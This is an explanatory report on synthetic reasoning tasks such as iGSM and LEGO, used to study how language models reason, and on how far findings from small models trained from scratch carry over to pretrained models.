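# Synthetic Reasoning Tasks as Testbeds for Language Models, and When Their Results Carry Over to Pretrained Models

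## What synthetic reasoning tasks are and how they are used

A synthetic reasoning task is a set of problems that a computer program generates, such as chains of variable assignments, logic puzzles, or grade-school arithmetic about invented quantities. Because the program builds every problem, the experimenter knows each one's structure, difficulty and correct solution. Researchers use these tasks to study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly to find out whether a model that gives right answers reaches them by the intended steps. The models in these studies are often small and trained only on generated problems. The models that people use every day are far larger and learned from trillions of words of mostly ordinary text. Researchers disagree about whether findings from the small models also hold for the larger ones.

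### Language models, trained from scratch and pretrained

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Repeating this over the whole training text is called next-token training. To answer a question, the model continues the text one token at a time, using each new token to help predict the next. Next-token training doesn't explicitly target reasoning, but if the training text contains worked sums, predicting it well requires correct sums, which the model can either compute or remember.

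Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in the text, and each layer in a stack revises these lists in turn. Inside each layer, attention heads move information from some positions to others. For example, a head might move what the model has computed about a name at its first mention to a later mention. The rest of the layer then processes each position separately. The number of layers, or depth, matters for reasoning because it limits how many times the model can revise the activations before producing its next token.

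In this report, a model trained from scratch starts with random parameters and learns only from generated data. These models are typically small. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads for most of their experiments on iGSM, a set of generated grade-school problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used the same approach with models of 124 million parameters.

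A pretrained model has already learned from a large corpus of mostly natural text and code. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a smaller example, with 1.3 billion parameters and a corpus of 4 trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a much larger one, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has roughly 13,000 times as many parameters as the iGSM models, or 400 times as many counting only its active parameters.

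Papers use "pretrained" and "from scratch" inconsistently. Ye and colleagues call their small model "pretrained", meaning pretrained on iGSM. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, use the same word for BERT, a Google model that had learned from ordinary text, and contrast it with a copy that starts from random parameters. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) has one experiment under the heading "synthetic pre-training" and another under "real-world pre-training". *EMO* (2026) applies "from scratch" to a model that learned from a trillion tokens of a natural corpus. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies hybrids, which train on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before natural text. From here on, "pretrained" means that a model has learned from a natural corpus,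 and "trained from scratch" means that it has not.

### What a generator does

A generator samples a hidden structure, renders it as text and keeps the exact solution. Here is a toy problem of three lines:

> Tom has 2 more apples than Ana.  
> Ana has 5 apples, and Lee has 9.  
> How many apples does Tom have?

The program first built a dependency graph, a diagram showing which quantities are needed to compute which others. In this graph, an arrow runs from Ana's apples to Tom's, and no arrow connects Lee's apples to either. The program picked the numbers at random and chose which quantity to ask about. It then filled in a sentence template for each part of the graph and shuffled the sentences, so the fact a solver needs first comes second. Finally, it followed the arrows and stored the solution: Ana has 5, so Tom has 5 + 2 = 7.

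The model sees only the sentences, but the experimenter also has the graph and can use it to control the problems in ways that no collection of textbook problems allows. Making Tom's number depend on a longer chain of people lengthens the solution by a known amount, while adding more people like Lee adds distraction without changing the solution. The usual measure of difficulty for arithmetic problems is op, the number of operations in the solution. Ye and colleagues count setting Ana's number as one operation and the addition as another, so the toy problem has an op of 2. This count isn't standard, however. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* uses the number of arrows in the graph, so equal values of op in two papers don't necessarily mean equally long problems.

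Ye and colleagues trained from scratch to avoid contamination. A corpus scraped from the internet may contain a test problem, or the same problem with different numbers, and then nobody can tell whether a pretrained model solved it or recalled it. With a generator, the experimenter can make sure that no test problem shares even its solution pattern with a training problem. A program can also check a model's solution line by line, so a person doesn't have to read it.

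The drawback is that a generated problem contains only the difficulties its designers included. Ye and colleagues left out common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that a burning candle gets shorter, and avoided large numbers by doing all arithmetic modulo 23 (after 22 the count starts again at 0). Their models learned how to sort out dependencies between quantities, which is one part of solving a real word problem.

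"Synthetic data" can also mean text that one language model writes to train another. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such text from "rule-generated" data. Synthetic reasoning tasks are rule-generated. Text from a language model is richer in style, but it can contain errors and comes with no answer that is guaranteed to be correct.

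### Training, fine-tuning and testing

Researchers use generated problems in three ways, and each gives different evidence. Training a small new model on them gives the most control, because the experimenter chooses everything the model sees, but the result primarily describes that model.

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes attempts and a program rewards the ones with correct answers. One set of generated problems concerned fictional people and asked, for example, for the nephew of a friend of somebody who likes birdwatching. Afterwards the models did better on all five benchmarks of real-world questions that require combining several facts, and the smallest model's scores rose by 56% to 131% relative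 to their starting values. Because facts about invented people don't help answer questions about the real world, Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to combine facts. When the models instead learned to imitate written-out solutions, they improved on the generated problems but not on the real ones. Reinforcement learning on real questions still worked better than on generated ones.

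*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a similar gain from generated logic problems, but accuracy fell to chance on problems about three times as deep as those in training. Such experiments show that generated problems can improve a model already trained on English text. They leave open whether a model trained only on generated problems would behave the same way.

The remaining use is to test a pretrained model without changing it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tests GPT-5 and other models this way on 27 settings of precisely specified tasks, such as binary addition. It had to leave out tasks whose rule a solver can infer only from many labelled examples, because that many examples do not fit into a prompt.

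The best-known example of testing, now mostly of historical interest, is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates, generated 50 variants of each, and tested 25 models on them. Accuracy fell when the numbers changed, and by up to 65% when a question gained an irrelevant clause. From this, Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating remembered steps rather than reasoning.

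Neither half of that result has held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with statistics that account for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change, and in half of those the change was explained by the variants containing larger numbers than the originals. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test with newly written irrelevant clauses, because the original set was never public. Accuracy again dropped sharply at first, but the drop shrank to between 0 and 2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero, once the test kept only clauses that a careful reader would also ignore. That filter removed most of the questions, leaving 117. Still, the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, a model from the 2024 study, so better models cannot be the whole explanation, and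 many of the "irrelevant" clauses were probably ambiguous.

### Where the tasks come from

Artificial problems are as old as neural networks, but current work on language models builds on a line that starts with bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. A simulated world, similar to a text adventure game, generated short stories with a vocabulary of about 150 words. One example is "John is in the playground. John picked up the football. Where is the football?" Each task isolated one skill as far as possible, so that a failure would point to a specific weakness. Two years later, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump left" into sequences of actions. It shifted attention from whether a network can learn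 a task to whether it can recombine what it has learned. *Pointer Value Retrieval*, by Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021), reduced reasoning to a single lookup, in which the first digit in a row of eleven determines which of the others is the answer. LEGO (2022) combined such steps into chains of variable assignments, and iGSM (2024) put them into full word problems with written solutions. With these two tasks, researchers also began to study the inside of the trained model.

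### Terms for what a model has learned

Test problems are in distribution when they come from the same source as the training problems. Lake and Baroni split the 20,910 SCAN commands at random, trained recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) on 80% of them and tested on the rest. The best network got 99.8% right. Test problems are out of distribution when they differ from the training problems in some stated way, and the results depend heavily on which way. In one experiment, the training data contained "jump" only as a command on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. On combinations with "jump", such as "jump twice", the best score was 1.2%. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%. The score was higher because the action of turning left also occurs in the correct output for commands like "walk left", which appeared many times in the training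 data.

Length generalization is success on problems that need more steps than any in training. Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. The score rose to 60.2% when the experimenters imposed the correct length, so part of the difficulty was stopping at the right point. The accuracy of transformers on iGSM declines more gradually. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on problems with up to 15 operations, and it solved nearly all new problems in that range. It also solved 58% of problems with 23 operations, where always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

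Written steps, or chain of thought, are the text a model produces before its answer, and one instance of this text is called a trace. For the toy problem, a good trace would be "Ana has 5, so Tom has 5 + 2 = 7". If a model answers "7" at once, any reasoning is hidden, meaning that it took place in the model's activations. Written and hidden reasoning can occur together. For example, a model that writes the trace above, which doesn't mention Lee, has somehow ruled out Lee as irrelevant before writing it.

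A probe is a tool for investigating such hidden reasoning. To test whether the model has determined by the end of the question if the answer depends on Lee, a researcher records the model's activations at that point for many problems and trains a small classifier to predict from them which quantities the answer requires. The model's parameters stay fixed. If the classifier succeeds on new problems, the information was present in the activations, though the model may not use it. A classifier that is too flexible could also work out which quantities are required on its own, so Ye and colleagues ran the same probes on a transformer with random parameters for comparison.

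A shortcut is an unintended procedure that gives the right answers on the training problems but fails elsewhere. *Pointer Value Retrieval* gives an example in a version of the task with four pictures of digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer to the picture that holds the answer. Values from 0 to 3 point to the top right, and higher values point to the two lower pictures. During training, the digits 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right, and each lower position also had digits that never appeared there. The test consisted entirely of these missing cases. A network that had learned the pointer rule would have done just as well on them, but two standard image networks scored 100% on the training problems and below chance on the test. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues traced the errors to a regularity in the training data. A pointer of 0 never occurred with an answer of 1,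 2 or 3, and the networks had learned to rule those answers out. An ordinary in-distribution test cannot expose this kind of shortcut, because the same regularity holds in the test data.

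## Arguments for and against extrapolating from small models

Claims about how far results from small models carry over differ even within a single research programme. Ye and colleagues write that they "refrain from overstating that our findings directly apply to foundation models like GPT-4". Yet the goal in the abstract of a 2024 conference tutorial on the same programme is to discover "universal laws of all LLMs" (large language models).

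### The case for small models

Besides avoiding contamination, Ye and colleagues needed more data than GSM8K's training set, whose roughly 7,500 problems are far too few to train a model from scratch. GPT-4 could write more, but the new problems might well follow the few thousand solution patterns already in the set. The harder iGSM problems have at least 90 trillion solution patterns, a count nobody could make for a corpus scraped from the web. The model has roughly 100 million parameters, so it cannot have succeeded by memorizing patterns.

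Small models also make it easier to identify what caused an effect, because a researcher can change one thing, retrain and compare. Researchers can avoid training by comparing models that other people have already trained, but *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can mislead. For example, newer models need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could be the reason, but over the same years developers also chose training data that looks more like the benchmarks, and comparing published models doesn't show which change caused the improvement. König and colleagues call an experiment's result internally valid if the change caused the effect, and statistically valid if the effect is not a fluke of a few runs.

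Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a co-author of the iGSM paper, argues in *Architecture Design and the Magic of Canon Layers* (2025) that chance results are a serious problem in ordinary pretraining, at least at the scale universities can afford. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, changing the random starting weights or the order of the data can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, so a 2% gain from a new design may be due to chance. Natural text also mixes skills, so a model can get better at predicting it by memorizing facts, without getting better at reasoning. Allen-Zhu compares generated tasks to the frictionless planes and vacuum chambers of physics, which remove whatever hides the effect being studied.

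He later pretrained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly to check whether his small-model results held in real pretraining. In *Canon Layers at Scale where Synthetic Pretraining Resonates in Reality* (2026), he concludes that for telling architectures apart, "the roles turned out closer to the reverse". On some reasoning skills, nearly all the large models scored close to chance, so the large-scale experiment couldn't distinguish designs that the small-scale one could. One run at the largest size cost about $100,000, and a run on generated data costs 100 to 1,000 times less than a run in this study.

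All this shows that small experiments are good at detecting differences. Whether the same differences exist in a pretrained model is a question of external validity, and König and colleagues point out that no number of small runs can answer it; that requires training or examining a larger model. They also find that predictions from small models fail especially when the training recipe changes, and a model trained on iGSM differs from a chatbot in recipe as well as size. The measurement differs too, since researchers use accuracy on iGSM as a proxy for mathematical reasoning in general. If it is a poor proxy, even a carefully run experiment lacks what König and colleagues call construct validity.

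### Objections and replies

Before it sees a logic puzzle, a pretrained model already has knowledge of the world and attention heads that learned from other text to find, copy or compare things. The procedure that is easiest for a model trained from scratch to learn may not be the easiest for a model that can reuse these parts. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the general point in the essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that what works best on a toy problem may not work best at full scale.

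*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) supports this with an experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues. Two models learned the same set of instructions and were then tested on the same new combinations of them. One had learned by acting in a simulated environment, the other by classifying screenshots of it. The first got every new combination right, and the second did substantially worse. Most people would have thought the difference in setting irrelevant to the language, and an experimenter simplifying the task would have removed it. Carvalho and Lampinen compare such an experimenter to a doctor who studies the heart only in patients lying at rest.

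One reply is that a generator can also vary how rich its data is. Lampinen's own examples include a toy experiment in which transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Models trained on few distinct problems treated every new problem as one they had already seen, while those trained on more than a certain number could solve unfamiliar ones. The experiment showed that variety matters using only an artificial task, although a generator can only add the kinds of variety its designers think of.

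A reader of Lampinen's essay gives a different reply, arguing that psychologists who use artificial stimuli test people with a lifetime of ordinary experience, and so learn what solution that experience produced. This argument would support testing pretrained models on generated problems, but not training models only on those problems.

Another objection is that some abilities may appear only in large models. König and colleagues note that any such ability, by definition, cannot be studied in small ones. Allen-Zhu answers that small models often lack an ability because natural text contains too few examples of it, especially examples of medium difficulty. Given plenty of generated examples, graded from easy to hard, small models learn to follow long chains of facts without writing out the steps. This is a good answer to the claim that such abilities require a large model, but it doesn't show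 that a large model that learns the ability from examples scattered across the web computes the answer in the same way.

The goal of training may also differ. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, make this point about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Several studies had explained this ability as a hidden form of gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. But the transformers in those studies were trained only on rows of examples followed by a query, so training directly rewarded learning from examples. A pretrained model acquires the same ability as a by-product of predicting text.

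This objection mostly doesn't apply to the iGSM experiments, because they use ordinary next-token training and differ from pretraining only in the text. Chatbots, however, go through further stages, including reinforcement learning. Allen-Zhu deliberately leaves those out because otherwise nobody could tell which stage produced a gain, so his conclusions are about models before those stages.

Lampinen worries most about "setting your own homework", a phrase he credits to his colleague Daan Wierstra. A researcher who believes that the mind works by logical inference will naturally design a logic problem, then find that a logical system does well on it. The same worry applies to iGSM, where every problem is a dependency graph. A model has to track dependencies to solve these problems, so finding that it does is weak evidence about what models do with ordinary text.

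Still, the designer of a task doesn't determine everything the model learns. Ye and colleagues found signs that their model also computed dependencies that no solution in its training data required. Lampinen says he has made this mistake himself, but he considers toy problems a useful start. He and Carvalho recommend that researchers vary the proposed solution while keeping the task fixed, and vice versa.

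A difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle underlies these exchanges. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott applies it to language models in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, which reviews Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. To justify carrying a result from a small model to a large one, a researcher must know that the two work alike in the relevant respects, but a researcher who already knew how the large model worked wouldn't need the small one.

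Steel's solution comes from toxicology. Aflatoxins, a group of poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and researchers may not test them on people. So they compared how the three species break the poison down. Mice neutralize it very effectively in the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans do not, so the rat was the better model. The researchers only had to check the stages where a difference was likely and would matter, rather than trace the whole process in humans. Language models should be easier to check in this way than people, because anyone can examine the activations of a pretrained model whose parameters are public.

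In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Liu takes seriously the complaint that a toy result which holds in a real model "may work for entirely different reasons". He proposes starting from the toy model and making either the data or the network more realistic, one feature at a time, until the behaviour changes. The last change then shows what the toy model was missing.

How practical it is to check a small-model result in a more realistic setting depends on the subject. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) points out that toy studies of fine-tuning use the same training method as real alignment work, so checking their lessons there takes relatively few resources. For claims about pretraining, each step towards realism takes more resources than the last.

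### Five kinds of conclusion

How much these objections matter depends on what a researcher concludes. Showing that something exists, such as a transformer that can learn a certain skill, requires the least evidence. Researchers most often overstate their results when they conclude that something is impossible.

If a single model can reliably multiply two four-digit numbers that weren't in its training data, without written steps, that proves a transformer can do it. If a small model gets the products wrong, that shows only that this model didn't learn multiplication from this training. Another model might learn it with more layers, more examples, or training that starts with two-digit numbers.

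An existence claim therefore needs only one success and a test that rules out shortcuts. Ye and colleagues have both for iGSM, and no later result about larger models can undo that. But their result shows only that suitable parameters exist and that one kind of training found them. Allen-Zhu's slogan for the gap between what an architecture can express and what it learns is "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". Whether training on web text also finds such parameters remains open.

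A claim that models cannot do a task covers every size of model and every kind of training, so one failure is very weak evidence for it. Carvalho and Lampinen note that when a model fails to generalize from simple data, we can't be sure whether the model or the data is inadequate. Failures of large models are no more reliable as evidence. Allen-Zhu's pretrained models, with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly guessed when they had to combine two stated facts without written steps, while transformers with under 100 million parameters learned to combine more than two facts from suitable data.

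A claim that models cannot learn something carries over from small models only if the failures persist as researchers add size, data and variety, or if there is a mathematical proof. Even a proof applies only where its assumptions hold. In 1967 E. M. Gold proved, under certain assumptions, that a learner cannot acquire even fairly simple languages from examples alone. The result lent support to a long-running argument that humans must be born with the foundations of grammar. Language models have since learned a good deal of syntax from text.

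Correct answers alone can't establish a model's mechanism, because different procedures can give the same answers. Shen and colleagues show how easily claims about mechanism are overextended. The claim that some transformer parameters carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt is an existence claim. It gives little support to the claim that pretrained models learn from examples in this way, which covers all the parameters that pretraining produces.

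Extrapolating from small models also requires criteria for when two models have the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five. Two attention heads might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of parameter space. In his view, only the first is necessary, though agreement on the others strengthens the case. He suggests that a mechanism is a good candidate to appear in many models if it works directly on tokens and helps predict the next one, as a head that attends to the previous word does. By that standard, a mechanism useful only for iGSM's arithmetic modulo 23 is a poor candidate.

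Rankings, such as "design A beats design B", can hold despite large changes because only the order has to stay the same. The order can still flip if one design benefits more from size or natural data. König and colleagues cite work in which the ranking of training datasets changed when other settings did, so a fair comparison needs each design at its own best settings. The larger experiment must also be able to detect the difference. Allen-Zhu argues that when two designs score within a point of each other, the experiment often can't distinguish them. His own rankings largely held in the 64 pretrained models, so rankings have stronger direct evidence for carrying over than other kinds of conclusions.

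A quantitative law is the hardest kind of result to carry over, because the numbers themselves have to hold. Laws that predict a model's error on text from its size and the amount of training data have generally been accurate. In one case König and colleagues cite, researchers predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. But several studies found that such laws hold only while the composition of the training data stays the same, and predictions of benchmark scores have been less consistently accurate. Because replacing web text with iGSM changes the composition completely, a curve showing how accuracy on iGSM rises with model size cannot be used to predict a pretrained model's accuracy. That prediction would require pretraining several models on natural text and fitting the curve again.

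## Following a chain of variable assignments in LEGO

LEGO is a useful first case because Zhang and colleagues gave the same problems to pretrained BERT and to a copy with random starting parameters. Apart from chance, any difference between the two models' results comes from pretraining.

### The task

LEGO stands for "Learning Equality and Group Operations". A problem is a list of clauses of the form *a* = *gx*, where *a* is a variable, *g* is an operation, and *x* is either a starting value or another variable. The operations form a group acting on a set of values, which means that every operation turns each value in the set into a value in the set, two operations in a row have the same effect as some single operation, and some operation undoes each one. In the main version, the values are 1 and −1. The operation + leaves a value unchanged, and − flips its sign.

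The clauses link up into one chain, but they appear in shuffled order. Zhang and colleagues give this example:

> a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e

Reading from the left, a is 1, so b is −1 and e is also −1. The next two clauses are no help yet, because d depends on f, and c depends on d. The last clause gives f = −1, and going back with that value gives d = 1 and then c = 1. (The values that the paper prints for c, e and f are wrong.)

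The model has to give the value of every variable without writing out any of its reasoning. It reads all the clauses at once, and a simple classifier turns the activations at the start of each clause into an answer of 1 or −1, so guessing gets 50% right.

To test length generalization, Zhang and colleagues used problems with 12 variables but trained the model on the answers for only the first six in the chain. They then tested it on all 12. A transformer has to learn what each position in a text means, so a model trained only on short texts may fail on longer ones simply because the later positions are unfamiliar. The design avoids this confound because every problem has the same length and the shuffling puts early parts of the chain in every position.

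### One layer repeated, or twelve different ones

The experiments compare BERT, which has 12 layers with separate parameters, and ALBERT, a variant of BERT that applies a single layer 12 times. Trained from scratch on the answers for all 12 variables, both did well on new problems. When trained on answers for only the first six, BERT scored somewhat above chance on the seventh variable and no better than chance on later ones. ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and above chance on the ninth.

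ALBERT also has far fewer parameters than BERT, which might have forced it to find a simpler solution. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained a narrow BERT with about as many parameters as ALBERT. It did much worse, staying near 50% on the third variable even though its training included the answers. ALBERT's advantage therefore seems to come from repeating the same layer.

Their explanation is that ALBERT learns something like a "for-loop", an instruction that a computer repeats a set number of times. If one pass through the layer works out the next variable in the chain, further passes can work out variables beyond those in training. In line with this, ALBERT's accuracy on the seventh variable rose as soon as it had mastered the first six, while BERT's rose slowly.

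Zhang and colleagues found more evidence by training a probe for each layer to read a variable's value from the activations at that variable. If a model runs a loop that resolves one variable per pass, each variable in the chain should become readable one layer after the previous one, giving a straight line on a plot of layer against position in the chain. ALBERT's results were closer to a straight line than BERT's, though not perfectly straight. Length generalization also improved when ALBERT made a random number of passes, between 6 and 12, during training. This encourages a loop because the answer must be ready after different numbers of passes.

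However, the loop can't always be as simple as one step per layer. In another experiment, networks with 12 layers received chains of 20 variables, with answers for the first 14. They generalized better than on shorter chains, and pretrained BERT improved the most. A network that resolved one variable per layer could resolve only 12 variables. It could go further by combining clauses before resolving any values. For example, b = −a and c = −b together mean c = +a, whatever a is. If a network merges neighbouring clauses like this, each round doubles the distance it can cover, so five rounds are enough for 20 variables. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a more compact method but don't identify it.

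More recent work on pretrained models shows that a probe can find an answer well before the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave 16 pretrained models short Python programs with one-digit answers. At each layer, they tried to read the answer with a probe. They also copied the same activations into a prompt with the program removed and let the remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, when both methods eventually worked, copying started working an average of 10.7 layers later than the probe, or 38% of the model's depth. The LEGO plots therefore show when a value becomes readable, which may not be when the network takes the next step.

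The more general conclusion that depth helps multi-step reasoning is better supported. In LEGO, deeper networks trained from scratch generalized better. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that in pretrained language models, too, depth correlates closely with multi-step reasoning done without writing out the steps.

### What pretraining adds

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained BERT on LEGO, again with answers for only six variables. It generalized to the rest of the chain far better than BERT trained from scratch, and needed far fewer passes over the training data. BERT's failure to go much beyond six variables when trained from scratch was therefore due to its random starting parameters rather than its design, though a researcher who had trained only from scratch could easily have blamed the design.

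Pretrained BERT did just as well on LEGO when Zhang and colleagues replaced "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens, which suggests that its performance doesn't depend on prior knowledge of what those symbols mean.

The LEGO paper distinguishes two steps in working out a clause such as b = −a. A network must first connect this "a" with the "a" in another clause, where its value is given. The paper calls this step association, and it depends only on the two tokens being identical, however far apart they are. The network must then carry the value across the clause from a to b and flip its sign. The paper calls this step manipulation, and it involves only nearby tokens.

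Pretrained BERT turned out to have attention heads for both jobs before it had seen a single LEGO problem. In some heads, each token attends to the other occurrences of the same token. In others, each token attends to its neighbours. Both patterns are useful in ordinary text, where a name often comes up more than once and neighbouring words usually belong together. (Induction heads, which a later section covers, also look for earlier occurrences of a token.)

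To test whether these heads cause the advantage, Zhang and colleagues built them into a network that had not been trained on natural text, a procedure they call "mimicking". Starting from random parameters, they chose two heads in every layer and trained them on random token sequences that contained no language or reasoning problems. One head learned to attend equally to all other copies of the same token, and the other learned to spread its attention over five neighbouring positions with weights in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 2, 1.

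After this preparation, BERT learned LEGO much better than it did from purely random parameters, closing most of the gap to pretrained BERT. This is strong evidence that the network doesn't need knowledge from natural text to get most of the benefit. It is weaker evidence about how pretrained BERT gains its advantage, because pretraining might produce the same benefit in another way. A more direct test would be to disable the association heads in pretrained BERT and see whether its advantage disappears.

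Accuracy varied considerably between training runs, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small training set of 120,000 problems. Still, in all three runs they show, ALBERT and pretrained BERT generalized better than BERT trained from scratch.

A harder version of LEGO uses the six symmetries of a triangle as its operations. Their order matters, since rotating a triangle and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping and then rotating it. Networks trained from scratch had trouble learning even the training answers. Pretraining helped more than in the main version, and mimicking helped at least as much as pretraining, but no network could solve more than one variable beyond those it was trained on. Having the right attention heads makes the task easier to learn but doesn't guarantee a general solution.

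### From LEGO back to language

If association and manipulation also matter in ordinary text, building them into a network should reduce the computation needed for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested this with LEGO attention, which replaces learned heads with fixed ones that need little computation. One fixed head connects identical tokens, and two others pass on information from the special markers that BERT places at the start of a text and between sentences. A convolution, which combines each token with its neighbours in a fixed-size window, handles manipulation.

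The researchers pretrained two versions on BERT's usual task, which is mainly filling in missing words. One version had only the fixed heads and the convolution, while the other also kept three ordinary heads per layer. They compared both with standard BERT on held-out text and on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage.

| Network | Validation loss (lower is better) | SQuAD F1 score (higher is better) |
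|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 1.49 | 88.2 |
| Fixed heads only | 1.66 | 82.5 |
| Fixed and ordinary heads | 1.47 | 88.1 |

The version with only fixed heads learned quickly at first and then fell behind, so language needs kinds of attention that LEGO doesn't. The mixed version is smaller and faster than BERT and performed about as well, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that LEGO led to a model that needs less computation. That is still a success for a toy task, although Zhang and colleagues tested it only at the scale of BERT, which is tiny by today's standards. Later work on Canon layers, another component that mixes neighbouring tokens, takes the same approach much further.

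### Counting minus signs

In the example above, c is the last variable in the chain and the only one that appears just once. A network can therefore identify c and find its value by counting the minus signs instead of following the chain. There are two, an even number, so c is 1. Counting works because the order of the operations doesn't matter in the main version of LEGO.

BERT and ALBERT seem to have discovered this shortcut when they were trained from scratch on the answers for all 12 variables. They learned the last variable before almost all the others, and as they did, their accuracy fell on some variables they had already learned. Accuracy on the last variable later dropped too, then rose with the rest, which suggests that the networks had replaced the shortcut with a method that works for the whole chain.

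To measure the harm, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the first five variables and compared them with networks that were also given the answers for the last one. The second group did worse on the variables just beyond the fifth, even though it had strictly more information. The shortcut can also fail when a clause is repeated. Repeating b = −a in the example changes no values, but it raises the count of minus signs to three, so the shortcut would give c = −1.

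Neither pretrained BERT nor BERT after mimicking learned the last variable earlier than the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that with the right attention heads in place, a network learns to follow the whole chain before it finds the shortcut. The preference for this shortcut is thus another result from training from scratch that didn't carry over to pretrained models.

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, trained BERT and ALBERT from scratch on three versions of LEGO, one after the other. Each version used a different reflection of a triangle, which worked like the sign flip in the main version of LEGO. The networks were trained on chains of four variables and tested on chains of up to six. ALBERT handled the longer chains and learned each new version faster than the last. BERT stayed near chance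 on the longer chains, and in one of four runs it failed to learn the later versions at all.

Redman and colleagues found other signs that the two networks work differently. ALBERT needed at least four layers to solve chains of four, as a loop would, while BERT could solve them with two if it had enough attention heads. In small versions of the networks, ALBERT mostly attended from each clause to the preceding one in the chain. BERT's later layers concentrated on a single token in the first clause, which looks more like a shortcut. Redman and colleagues caution that they haven't shown these attention patterns cause the answers.

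Both networks almost completely forgot each version while learning the next, but mixing in 1% of the old training problems largely prevented this. In a further test, the networks had to solve chains that combined operations from different versions. ALBERT could learn this if its training gradually mixed the versions, and it reached about the same accuracy as when it had trained on the combined task from the start. BERT couldn't, and Redman and colleagues conclude that the shortcut it learned early on had become entrenched. However, they didn't test pretrained BERT, and in the original experiments pretraining had kept BERT from taking the shortcut.

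### Shortcuts that survive, and shortcuts in pretrained models

A network can keep using a shortcut after it finds a better method. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on short programs. Each program had 16 assignments, such as "b = 8" or "q = b", followed by a question about one variable. Finding the answer took up to four steps, and the program included other chains of assignments as distractions. Unlike in LEGO, each variable was given a value before another line used it, and the number stayed the same along the chain.

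The network learned in three phases. First it learned only that the answer is a digit, which got about 12% right. Then accuracy jumped to 56%, because the network had learned to answer with the number on the first line or, if there was none, the number on the second. This often worked because the program generator favoured long chains, which usually have to start near the top. Finally, accuracy rose above 99.9%. Training runs from six random starting points all went through the same phases.

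To see how the trained network found its answers, Wu and colleagues ran it on two copies of a program that differed only in the number at the start of the relevant chain, then copied activations from one run into the other. If the answer changed to the other number, those activations must have carried the information. For most programs, the number moved along the chain line by line in the middle layers. But when the answer was on the first line, the number often moved straight to the end of the program in an early layer. The network had kept its old shortcut and used the general method only when the shortcut would have failed.

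This affected accuracy on unfamiliar problems. When the answer wasn't near the top, the network remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, more than three times as long as any in training. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell much faster as the number of steps grew, and dropped sharply for programs much shorter or longer than the training programs. An average over all test problems would have hidden that the network had learned a general method.

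Wu and colleagues also tried to read the values of all the variables from the activations at the end of each line. Their best probe recovered the complete list only 9% of the time, so the network evidently doesn't need to assemble the list in one place. Pretrained models seem at least to use specialized heads for this kind of lookup too. Wu and colleagues cite work by Davies and colleagues, who traced this lookup in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one other component.

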